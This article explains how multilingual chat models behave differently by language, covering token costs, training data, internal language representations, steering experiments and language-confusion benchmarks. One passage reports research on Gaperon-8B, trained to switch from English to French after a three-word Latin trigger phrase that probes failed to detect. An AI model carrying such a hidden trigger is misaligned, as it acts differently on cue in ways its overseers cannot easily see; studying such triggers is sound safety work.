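# Language-dependent behaviour of multilingual chat models and how to test for it

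## What can change when a prompt changes language

A multilingual chat model, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, converses in many languages using a single set of learned parameters. A person who writes to one of these models in Hindi uses the same system as a person who writes in English, but the two may get different answers. People ask these models about their health, savings and jobs, and few ask the same question in two languages, so most users would have no way of noticing any difference.

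*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) tests five open models on 20 advice questions in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. One of the questions is "How do I improve the quality and duration of my sleep?" If a user asks a model this in English and then in Hindi, the response language may not match the prompt, with the Hindi question answered in English or English sentences mixed into a Hindi reply. The tone may change from clinical to encouraging. The content may also change, with other remedies, less detail, or a daily schedule that assumes different meals and working hours. If the user then asks how many sleeping tablets are safe to take, the model may answer in one language and refuse in the other.

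The prompt language is the language the user writes in, and the response language is the language the model answers in. They usually match, but a user can write in Hindi and ask for a reply in English. When a model's behaviour differs between languages, either the prompt language or the response language could be responsible. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, found that in translation tasks the output language influenced a model's internal representations more than the input language did.

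Chat models detect the language of a prompt, and their behaviour changes measurably with it. Most of these changes are small compared with the variation between conversations, or between two wordings of the same question. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares the values Claude displays in 20 languages along four dimensions, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. Together, the four dimensions capture 15% of the variation in those values, so shifts along them between languages can account for at most 15%. Some tests show a larger effect. Jain and Chopra gave the model Qwen3-14B a quiz about national cultures and found that its accuracy differed significantly between languages, but not when they replaced one random string of characters with another at the end of each question.

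Researchers know only some of the causes. Anthropic does not yet know which properties of its training data produce the differences it found, but suggests that the amount and kind of text in each language may contribute. Either would take effect while developers build the chat model, a process that begins with splitting text into pieces.

### Tokens

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model then writes its reply one token at a time. Developers derive the list of possible tokens from a large sample of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring units that occur together most often, until the list reaches a chosen length. The European model in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) has a list of 128,000 tokens.

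Because English dominates most such samples, common English words end up as single tokens while words in many other languages stay in several pieces. Earlier work found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English, and *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) revisits this imbalance with current tokenizers. The size of the imbalance depends heavily on the tokenizer. In the comparison in *M-GATE* (2026), a text in any script needs at most about 3.4 times as many tokens as a similar English one with Google's tokenizer, but a Khmer text needs about 13 times as many with the tokenizers of Mistral and NVIDIA.

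Providers charge by the token, so the same content costs more in a language that needs more tokens. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) estimates the monthly cost of a hypothetical customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. Assuming that the conversations have the same content and the bot replies in the customer's language, the service costs 56,640 rupees in English, 89,145 in Hindi and 283,601 in Odia. The difference in token counts can also mislead someone testing the model's behaviour. If Odia needs five times as many tokens as English, a reply limit of 500 tokens holds about as much content in Odia as 100 tokens would in English, and the limit will make the model look terse in Odia.

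### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model processes trillions of tokens of text, predicting each one from those before it. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Most of what a model learns about a language and the places where people speak it comes from this stage.

Much of the training text comes from the web, where W3Techs (2026), a survey of website technologies, found English on 49.7% of the sites whose language it could identify, Spanish on 6.1% and German on 6.0%. The models' output appears to be even more heavily English than the web. Few developers publish the language shares of their pretraining data, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them from what the models wrote. They gave each pretrained model only the marker that opens a text,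 had it write 100,000 passages, and used a language-identification program to measure the mix of languages, which they took as a guess at the mix in the training data. For comparison, they ran the same program on 100,000 documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use.

| Estimated share of text (%) | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
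| Common Crawl sample | 43.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The method is indirect, but for Llama 2, whose developers did publish the shares, the estimated order of the languages roughly matched the published one (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the ranking more than any single percentage, and the models in the table are newer, from 2024 and 2025. Still, the gap between 43% and the lowest estimate for a model, 73%, is wide enough that fairly large errors would not close it.

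Developers can make very different choices about training languages, as two openly documented training sets show. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe a Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model whose developers concentrated on Chinese and English. The multilingual portion of its pretraining corpus covers about 30 languages and makes up 4% of the total, with half of that portion in Romance languages.

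English makes up most of the training text partly because more of it is available and partly because of developers' incentives. Developers compete on benchmarks that are mostly in English or translated from it. Takase and Honda found that scores on maths and general-knowledge tests translated into Japanese rose with the total amount of training, whatever its language, while knowledge of Japanese culture rose only with training on Japanese text. A developer who cares mainly about the maths scores therefore has little reason to add Japanese, and may even have a reason to leave it out. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that lower-quality data in some languages, including Arabic and Japanese, considerably hurt results in English and Chinese.

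### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of text available for training, and a low-resource language has little, however many people speak it. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) classes English, Spanish and Japanese as high-resource, and Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai as low-resource, although Bengali has more speakers than Japanese.

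There is no agreed line between high-resource and low-resource languages. *EuroLLM-22B* treated German, Spanish, French and Italian as the high-resource languages besides English when collecting web text, and handled Chinese, Japanese and Russian with the rest. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted 20 high-resource languages, which had enough web text that the team could discard the worst of it. They randomly sampled the text in other languages without filtering it for quality, so a low-resource language may have poorer training text as well as less of it.

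The label is a rough guide to how well a model will do. On a set of primary-school maths problems, Takase and Honda found that the small Llama 3.1 model solved 78.8% in English, 62.4% in Russian and 54.8% in Swahili, the expected order. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 solved 96.0% in English but did better in Swahili (84.4%) than in Japanese (75.6%). Testers should therefore measure performance in the languages they care about rather than infer it from the label.

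### Post-training

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, normally in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example prompts paired with good responses to follow instructions and match the user's style and formality. In the alignment step, developers score alternative responses for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness and train the model towards the better ones. This step gives the model its character as an assistant and most of its habits of refusing.

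English also has the largest share of post-training data, even in projects meant to serve other languages. The model in *EuroLLM-22B* covers 35 languages, and its post-training data are 60% English, 20% multilingual and 20% code, mathematics and science. Apertus is again unusual, with 149 languages in the mixture. Many non-English examples also originate in English. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA made its multilingual post-training data from sentence pairs in two languages and machine translations of English examples in maths, code and science. Translated maths problems can teach a model to reason in Korean, but they contain very little about how a Korean speaker would expect it to decline a request or deliver bad news.

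How much this matters depends on how well what a model learns from post-training in English carries over to other languages, and the evidence is mixed. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that after further post-training in English alone, a multilingual model from Google translated as well as before, but its scores on a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly but consistently. Dhaliwal and colleagues tested the effect of adding a second language to English post-training, using 220 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on maths problems rose by a median of 8.4% in the added language, 3.4% in English, and 1.6% in languages not included in the post-training.

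These experiments measured skills with right and wrong answers, such as maths, so they are poor evidence of whether a gentle tone or a well-judged refusal carries over from English in the same way. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data, but it has not yet traced the differences it measured to particular data or stages of training.

### Why each difference needs its own test

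A model can answer in the right language and still give worse answers in some languages than in others. Jain and Chopra told each model which language to answer in, so the model's choice of language was largely not a factor in the comparison. A model judge, meaning a language model that grades other models' responses, still gave lower marks to answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than to those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check that the judge was not merely marking Hindi down, they translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher.

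The answers differed in outlook too. With every response translated into English, the judge could still match most of them to the culture associated with the original language, although none of the questions mentioned a culture. A tester who had checked only that Hindi questions got Hindi answers would have missed all of this. (The five models were small or medium-sized, so the size of the gap may not hold for the largest systems.)

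The tone of a reply can also change with the language while its content stays the same. Anthropic found Claude warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, and gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. Both replies might list the same weaknesses, and both would pass a fact-check, but the Hindi speaker could still come away with a higher opinion of the plan.

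Refusals need separate treatment because they determine whether there is an answer to compare. A model that is equally friendly and accurate about sleep in two languages may still refuse the question about tablets in only one of them, and everyday questions would never reveal this. A model can also refuse at the same rate in both languages but give very different answers to the questions it accepts. Anthropic notes that its own evaluations of Claude had already found differences between languages in how the model handles sensitive requests and in its knowledge.

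The four tests need different materials. A language-identification program can check the response language of thousands of replies without analysing their meaning. Tone has to be judged by human readers or a model. Testing content requires questions with known answers or, where there are none, careful side-by-side reading. Testing refusals requires both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, because a model that refuses everything in Swahili would look very safe if tested only on harmful requests.

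## How a chat model registers which language it is reading

A chat model normally has no separate component that detects language. An app may run a language-identification program on a message first, but the model itself receives only tokens. During pretraining, the model learns to represent the language of the text so far, because if it confused languages it would predict almost every word wrong. For example, the next word after "The capital of France" is probably "is", but after "La capitale de la France" it is probably "est". The model's representation of the language also helps shape what it writes.

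Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the values in this list, partly by drawing on the hidden states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token it could write next. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears in much of this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The language is represented by patterns across many of these numbers, not by any single one.

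### From script to concept and back

The script provides the earliest clue. Tokens in Hangul are almost certainly Korean. English and Spanish share an alphabet and even some whole words, such as "animal" and "no", so the model has to combine information from neighbouring tokens to tell them apart.

The first few layers also begin to link words to meanings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which neurons Llama 3.1 uses to work out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Neurons are single units within a layer, and each adds a fixed pattern to the hidden state when it activates. For the concept "capital", they found an English-specific neuron in layer 3 and a multilingual one in layer 4. For "state", they found an English-specific neuron in layer 0 and a multilingual one in layer 2. The labels come from automatically written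 descriptions and cover only a handful of neurons, so this is mainly an illustration.

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) gave Llama 3 8B the same 1,000 questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. They recorded the hidden state of each question's last token at every layer and plotted the results in two dimensions. Each language formed its own cluster in the first layers. The clusters moved together towards the middle layers and separated again in the last ones. Two other models behaved similarly. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the rest, so even the middle layers are not neutral between languages.

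The languages seem to share concepts in the middle of the model. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, including English, French and Chinese. They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. In each language, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The experiment shows that a shared route exists, but the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so the model may use other routes as well. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer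 Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages, along with decoding specific to each language.

Tezuka and Inoue looked for the neurons that move a sentence into the shared region. They calculated how much closer each neuron in the first 20 layers brought the hidden state to the region's centre. They then switched off the 1,000 neurons that did this most, about 0.2% of the total, and tested the model on factual questions it had previously answered reasonably well. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch. Switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers lowered the score by at most 0.04. The model clearly needs the selected neurons for Italian and Dutch, but switching them off lowered its score by only 0.15 in Japanese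 and 0.06 in Korean. The Korean result is puzzling because Korean starts further from the shared region and should depend more on neurons that close the gap. Perhaps the model relies less on the shared region for Korean, which would fit with Korean never fully merging.

The late layers turn concepts into words of a particular language. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) recorded how often each neuron in four open models activated on text in 21 languages, and identified those that activated mainly for one or two languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of these language-specific neurons were in layers 17 to 28, and few were in the first half of the layers. By the strictest criterion, Tibetan had 1,492 of these neurons, Hindi 781 and Chinese 681, compared with 298 for Spanish and 61 for English. Differences in script probably explain part of this variation, but Maltese,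 which uses the Latin alphabet, had 617. Related languages shared many neurons. Swedish and Danish, for example, had 290 in common.

Researchers disagree about whether language-specific neurons are also concentrated in the early layers. Studies of older models found them in both the early and late layers, as did Tezuka and Inoue. Gurgurov and colleagues found them mainly in the late layers, and Trinley and colleagues found them mainly in the final layers of Aya-23, a multilingual model from Cohere, when its input mixed two languages. These studies used different methods, but all found language-specific neurons in the late layers.

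Gurgurov and colleagues then tested whether these neurons control the response language. They asked six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in each of the 21 languages, switched off the neurons for the prompt language and boosted those for another. Llama 3.1 replied in the intended language in up to 55% of cases, and more reliably for high-resource languages such as Chinese and German. When they switched off the English neurons without boosting any others, the model answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. As they disabled more languages, it switched to Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. It still gave some replies in English, so something besides the identified neurons must also keep the model writing in English.

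### Do models think in English?

In 2024 several research groups argued that multilingual models work internally in English. The best-known paper, *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler and colleagues, used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from a middle layer into token probabilities as if it had come from the last layer. When the prompt was in another language, the English word for the answer often appeared in the middle layers, and the word in the target language appeared only near the last layer. That same year, Zhao and colleagues proposed a general workflow in which a model converts a question into English, reasons about it, and converts the answer back.

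Most of the models in that early work had trained overwhelmingly on English. Trinley and colleagues applied the logit lens to three models with different training mixes. When Llama 3.1 translated from English into Chinese, English dominated until the final layers. Chinese-LLaMA-2 is a Llama model with extensive further training on Chinese, and Chinese dominated most of its layers during the same task. Aya-23, whose developers had balanced its training languages, showed several languages at once in its later layers. English was still the strongest, but the others included Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target.

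The logit lens is also limited because it matches every concept to the nearest word, even a concept that belongs to no language. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds directions for concepts from matched stories in five languages. In the middle layers, the part specific to Mandarin was only 9–12% of the size of the whole, which suggests that the concepts were largely shared. But directions built from the same stories tended to promote tokens in different scripts in different models. In one Qwen model, 376 of the directions promoted a token in a script that none of the stories used. The nearest word therefore depends on the model as well as the text. The 2024 observation holds for English-heavy models, but "thinks in English" is too strong as a general claim.

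Some models may still perform better with English in the prompt, even when they reply in another language. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, left maths problems in their original languages but replaced the worked examples in the prompt with English ones. The accuracy of GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose by 6.5 percentage points, while Chinese examples made almost no difference. With the English examples, most of its answers were no longer in the language of the problem. When the researchers added an instruction to answer in that language, 97% of answers were in it, and accuracy was still 74.6%, compared with 70.8% with the original examples.

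### The language axis

The standard way to check whether hidden states contain the language is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of their numbers. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev, 2025) reports that in two small models, one number per token, its position along a single direction in the last layer, was enough to tell English from Spanish, Russian, Chinese or Hindi with 96–100% accuracy. A direction that separates two languages in this way is a language axis.

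In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used much larger samples to find the axis between English and Chinese. Srivastav ran 10,000 to 20,000 pairs of translated sentences from United Nations documents through a model and saved the hidden state of each sentence's last token at every layer. Srivastav then centred the data by subtracting the average hidden state μ, and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to get 150 candidate directions for each layer. For each candidate, Srivastav compared the gap between the two languages' averages with the spread within each language, and kept the direction that separated the languages best. This direction, scaled to length 1, is d.

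The position of any hidden state h on the axis is then

z = (h − μ) · d

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. To take invented figures, English sentences might average z = −3 and Chinese sentences z = 5. A sentence with z = 4 would then almost certainly be Chinese.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can identify the prompt language from a model's hidden states even if no later layer uses that information.

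Language information is also hard to remove. Punglia and colleagues identified ten directions that captured differences between translations of the same maths problems into eleven languages, and deleted them from the hidden states. In three of four models, the accuracy of a probe trained before the deletion fell to between 24% and 36% (chance is 9%). But a new probe trained on the edited hidden states identified the language more than 99.7% of the time, so the information was still present in other directions. This does not show whether the model uses it.

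A probe can also miss a signal that the model does use. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had deliberately trained it to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. Probes trained on ordinary French and English sentences classified the text as English through much of the middle and late layers, until the last few. Yet disrupting the hidden state of the phrase's last token at any layer almost entirely prevented the switch. The researchers suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the direction for ordinary French, though they add that this direction is poorly defined in those layers. The phrase was an artificial addition to a single model, so the result shows that a probe can miss such a signal but gives little evidence about how models normally register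 a prompt in French.

### Steering as a causal test

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers can change the hidden state along it and see whether the output changes. Srivastav steered the models with

h′ = h + αΔd

where h′ is the altered hidden state, Δ is the average distance between the two languages along the axis, and α sets the strength. With α = 1, an English hidden state moves as far as the typical gap between English and Chinese. With α = 5, it moves five times as far. The model's parameters stay the same, and the remaining layers continue from the altered state.

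Srivastav ran this test on seven models of roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families, and generated about 1.32 million replies of up to 40 tokens. A large enough push in any direction might disrupt a model, so the controls applied pushes of the same size in random directions. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, with α = 5, steering towards Chinese produced replies in which 99.4% of characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for the random push. Steering towards English cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 86.6%.

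*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports a similar effect with a simpler method. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for one language's Wikipedia pages from the average for another's and added the difference at layer 16 of Llama 3.1. Over 10,000 tokens, 59% of the output was in Chinese characters, 17% was in other characters, and the rest belonged to no particular language.

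These results show that the axis can control the output language, but a strong push may work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines directions that switch a model from one task to another. The effective pushes were much larger than natural changes, and pushes of natural size did almost nothing. In a Qwen model, the direction for a different task worked about as well as the intended one, while a random direction was much weaker, so random pushes are a rather lenient control. Language steering can at least work with pushes of natural size. Srivastav moved Qwen 3.5-2B from Spanish entirely into Chinese with α = 1 at layer 20, a push no larger than the usual gap between those languages.

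Srivastav also tried the opposite intervention, ablation, which sets z to zero and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. When Qwen 3.5-2B was writing Chinese, ablation in the early and middle layers had little effect. Ablation in layer 24, the last layer, cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6% and shifted the output towards English. Srivastav interprets this as a fallback to English but does not call the axis strictly necessary. That caution seems right, since Punglia and colleagues found so much language information outside the directions they removed.

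The layers that control language vary by model and by language pair. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23, but steering from English to Spanish worked in layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. Strong steering in roughly the last quarter of the layers often made the models repeat themselves. The table gives the share of steered replies, over every layer and strength tested, that were mostly in the target language and not too repetitive.

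| Successful replies (%) | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-2B | 28.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 6.6 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 14.7 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.9 | 34.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 11.1 | 46.4 |

The shares measure how wide the range of workable settings is, so steering can still succeed when the share is low. At their best settings, the four larger models in the table all reached complete control in both directions. Part of the advantage for English may come from the scoring, which counted Chinese characters and treated any text without them as English. But the two models that Srivastav tested on English and Spanish, scored with a language classifier instead, also moved more easily towards English. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction had a consistent advantage.

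### From output language to tone and opinions

Making a model reply in Hindi by pushing it along its language axis does not show that the same axis makes its replies warmer or changes its opinions. In Anthropic's comparison of 20 languages, Claude was warmer in Hindi than in English, and at least two mechanisms could produce such a difference. The model's representation of Hindi might directly affect tone, in which case a Hindi prompt should make even an English reply warmer. Or the tone might come from the words of the reply, because once a reply has begun in Hindi, the most probable continuation resembles the Hindi text the model trained on. In that case, the warmth should disappear when the model replies to a Hindi prompt in English.

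Existing steering experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. When Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 in French for its name and forced it to answer in Korean, it gave a Korean name, Kim Min-su. When they asked in Russian where it was from and forced it to answer in German, it said it came from Germany. The content changed with the language, but a Korean name may simply be the most likely way to finish that kind of Korean sentence.

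Srivastav checked whether steering preserved meaning and found that it did so only partly, even in one of the most successful settings. Of 18 Qwen 3.5-2B replies that steering switched cleanly from Chinese to English, 72% kept the facts of the original and 11% contradicted it, according to a model judge. The evaluation did not cover warmth or opinions. With so few replies, and a method that can damage text, it would be hard to tell a change of outlook from an error.

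A proper test would move the model along the language axis while keeping the response language fixed. Researchers could take several hundred English requests for advice or feedback, instruct an open model to reply in English, and push its hidden states towards Hindi by no more than the natural gap between the two languages. They would set aside any replies that slipped into Hindi. For opinions, the model could answer with a number on a scale, which looks the same in both languages. The controls should include random pushes and pushes towards another language, such as Russian, because a change that appears with any language would have little to do with Hindi. Judges who did not know which replies had been steered would rate warmth and coherence separately, since a reply damaged by steering can seem curt.

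The researchers should also run the test in reverse, giving the model Hindi prompts, asking for English replies and removing the Hindi component. If adding the component made replies warmer and removing it made them cooler, the language representation would be at least part of the cause. A null result would be harder to interpret, because a single axis captures only part of what the model represents about a language.

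No 2026 study appears to have run this experiment. The closest is *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether adding language directions to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-72B improves its cultural knowledge. The model answered multiple-choice questions about everyday life in different countries, such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. The questions were in English and each answer was a single letter, so the response language could not affect the result. Accuracy for individual countries rose by at most 1.5 percentage points and sometimes fell. Random directions had almost no effect on average, so the language directions did have an effect, but not a reliably useful one. This is weak evidence against the idea that the axis carries much cultural content. The experiment did not measure tone, and countries that share a language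 often had to share a direction.

Other work suggests that culture and values have their own directions. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) derives directions from English text about Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, and adding them made a Gemma model's output more likely to be attributed to those countries. In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), Mistral-7B gave different preferences and reasons when given the same dilemma in Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian. To change a model's values, however, the researchers steered along directions for the values themselves rather than the language axis.

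The most promising lead is that the model's internal representation of its assistant role varies with the language it is using, so its tone could plausibly vary too. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) looked for the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's default assistant behaviour from role-play, and repeated the search in 31 languages. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two separate estimates of the English direction had a similarity of 0.97, and two of the Swahili direction 0.89, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap, although nobody checked the machine-translated prompts by hand. Similarity was generally higher for languages with more text on the web, except for Chinese, at 0.62. Yoo and colleagues steered the model along the assistant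 directions but did not test whether steering it along the language axis would also move it along them.

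## Checking whether the model answers in the expected language

Language confusion occurs when a model answers wholly or partly in a language the user did not ask for or expect. Testing for it first makes sense because a reply in the wrong language spoils most later comparisons. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) calls it arguably more fundamental than task performance, since a model that never writes in the requested language produces no valid output to assess.

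### Levels of confusion and the pass rate

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test, the Language Confusion Benchmark. It distinguishes three levels of confusion. A model might answer an Arabic question entirely in English, switch to English for some lines, or write in Arabic with a stray English word. A line is all the text up to a line break, so it can hold several sentences. Some later studies split replies into sentences instead.

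The benchmark has 7,100 prompts and covers 15 languages. In the monolingual part, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in the same language without asking for it. In the cross-lingual part, the user writes in English and asks the model to answer in another language.

An automatic language identifier then checks each line of the reply. Marchisio and colleagues used one called fastText, and skipped lines of four words or fewer because it is less accurate on short text. A reply passes only if every line is in the expected language:

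line-level pass rate = replies with no wrong-language line ÷ all replies

If 100 Hindi prompts produce 92 replies entirely in Hindi, five in English and three in Hindi with an English paragraph, the pass rate is 92%.

Language identification tools cannot reliably label single words. The word-level test therefore looks for English dictionary words in replies that should be in a non-Latin script, and for characters from other scripts in replies that should be in a Latin-script language. The test covers only replies that passed the line-level test, so its results can mislead on their own. A model that answered 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English could still have a word-level pass rate of 100% if its one Arabic reply contained no English words.

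In the monolingual part, GPT-4o passed 98.9% of the time at line level and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 passed 99.0%, but its predecessor Llama 3 passed only 46.0%. Post-training in English seems to be the main reason for Llama 3's low score. On six languages, its pretrained version passed 94.7% of the time and its chat version 12.1%. Marchisio and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained Cohere model. Training on English examples alone lowered its pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, while a mixture with 10% multilingual examples raised it to 98.3%.

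Models do worse when the user asks for an answer in a language other than the prompt's. In the cross-lingual part, GPT-4o's pass rate fell to 92.4% and Llama 3.1's to 81.4%. These prompts were all in English, which probably made the task easier. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small Llama 3.1 passed 91% of the time on the same benchmark but only 33% on another set of questions, whose prompts were in languages such as German, Swahili and Chinese. The questions differed too, so the prompt language may not explain the whole gap.

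### What the identifier can get wrong

The result depends heavily on how the scorer treats English words. A Japanese writer may well use "AI" in a Japanese sentence. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored four models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, failing any reply that contained even one wrong-language word. The pass rate was 96.7% when English words were allowed and 63.3% when they counted as errors.

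In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided the benchmark because some of its prompts call for mixed languages and its identifier sometimes makes mistakes. They asked models to translate sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output counted as an error. Among the leading commercial models of 2025, the share of replies with such errors ranged from 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 5.07% for Qwen3-235B. This method is stricter and cleaner, but it detects only switches between scripts, so it could not detect Spanish in a Portuguese reply.

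Testers should therefore state their rule for English words and have someone who reads the language check a sample by hand.

### How a wrong-language word gets in

A model usually samples each token from the most probable candidates. A confusion point is a place in a reply where the model chooses, or could choose, a token in the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues found nine in a Cohere model's replies to 15 Chinese prompts. The model was sampling from an average of 3.6 candidates at these points, compared with 1.6 elsewhere, so the errors tended to occur where it had several plausible ways to continue. Nine cases are very few, but a larger test fits this explanation. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes less probable tokens more likely, lowered the model's word-level pass rate from 97.2% to 86.5%.

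Always taking the most probable token does not prevent language confusion. Zhang and colleagues found that a wrong-language token ranked first at 56.74% of the points where confusion could arise in Qwen3-8B. A token in the right language was among the top three at 99.29% of these points.

Part of the reason lies in how the model scores candidates. Each token has its own list of numbers, e, which the model compares with the final hidden state, h:

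score = h · e = |h| × |e| × cos θ

Here |h| and |e| are the lengths of the two lists, and cos θ measures how closely they point in the same direction. Since |h| is the same for every candidate, a token with a large |e| can score higher than one that matches the context better. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had an |e| in the top 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from low-resource languages. This could explain why Chinese characters appear in Hebrew text, but it cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese, which both have many tokens with a large |e|.

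### Prompts that mix languages

Bilingual people often mix languages in one message (code-switching) and rarely say which language they want the reply in. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 335 real chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English and found that only 45 specified the reply language. It then presents a benchmark that tests whether models can infer the expected language.

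The simple prompts are questions in one language with a few nouns from the other, and the model is expected to reply in the matrix language, the one that supplies the grammar. The complex prompts combine an instruction in one language with a text in the other, and the expected language depends on the task. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article probably wants the summary in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for edits to an English letter wants the letter to stay in English.

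Six native speakers, three of English and three of Korean, judged which language they would expect the reply to be in. The researchers kept the 537 simple prompts and 1,110 complex ones on which at least two people agreed. In more than 90% of cases, people said a reply in the wrong language would make them specify the language next time or reject the reply outright. To score the models, the researchers ran fastText on each sentence and took the majority language, so a few borrowed words did not affect the result. When the task was to rewrite a text, they ignored introductory remarks such as "Here is the revised draft".

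The five models passed 60.9–85.8% of the time on simple prompts and 57.9–68.0% on complex ones. When the prompt named the language, all five came close to 100%. They could write in the expected language but often failed to identify it when the prompt didn't name it.

Most of the failures occurred when the matrix language was English. If a simple English prompt contained Korean nouns, the models often replied in Korean, and the same happened with Chinese and Indonesian nouns. When the matrix language of a simple prompt was Korean, at least 97% of replies were in Korean.

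| Replies in English to English questions (%) | With Korean nouns | With Chinese nouns | With Indonesian nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71.7 | 79.4 | 44.4 |
| EXAONE 4 32B | 49.0 | 67.7 | 68.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 54.3 | 32.5 | 31.5 |

Oh and colleagues found that the models replied in Korean more often when the English questions with Korean nouns contained more Korean characters. The models were also significantly more likely to reply in the language of the last word, even if it belonged to a short inserted phrase. The language of the first word made no difference.

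These patterns suggest that the models choose a response language from rough cues. Their hidden states contain plenty of information about the prompt language, but a mixed prompt also requires a judgement about which language the user wants. Asking the models to choose a language before answering made most of them worse on simple prompts. On average, more than 92% of replies matched the language the model had chosen, so most of the errors came from choosing the wrong language.

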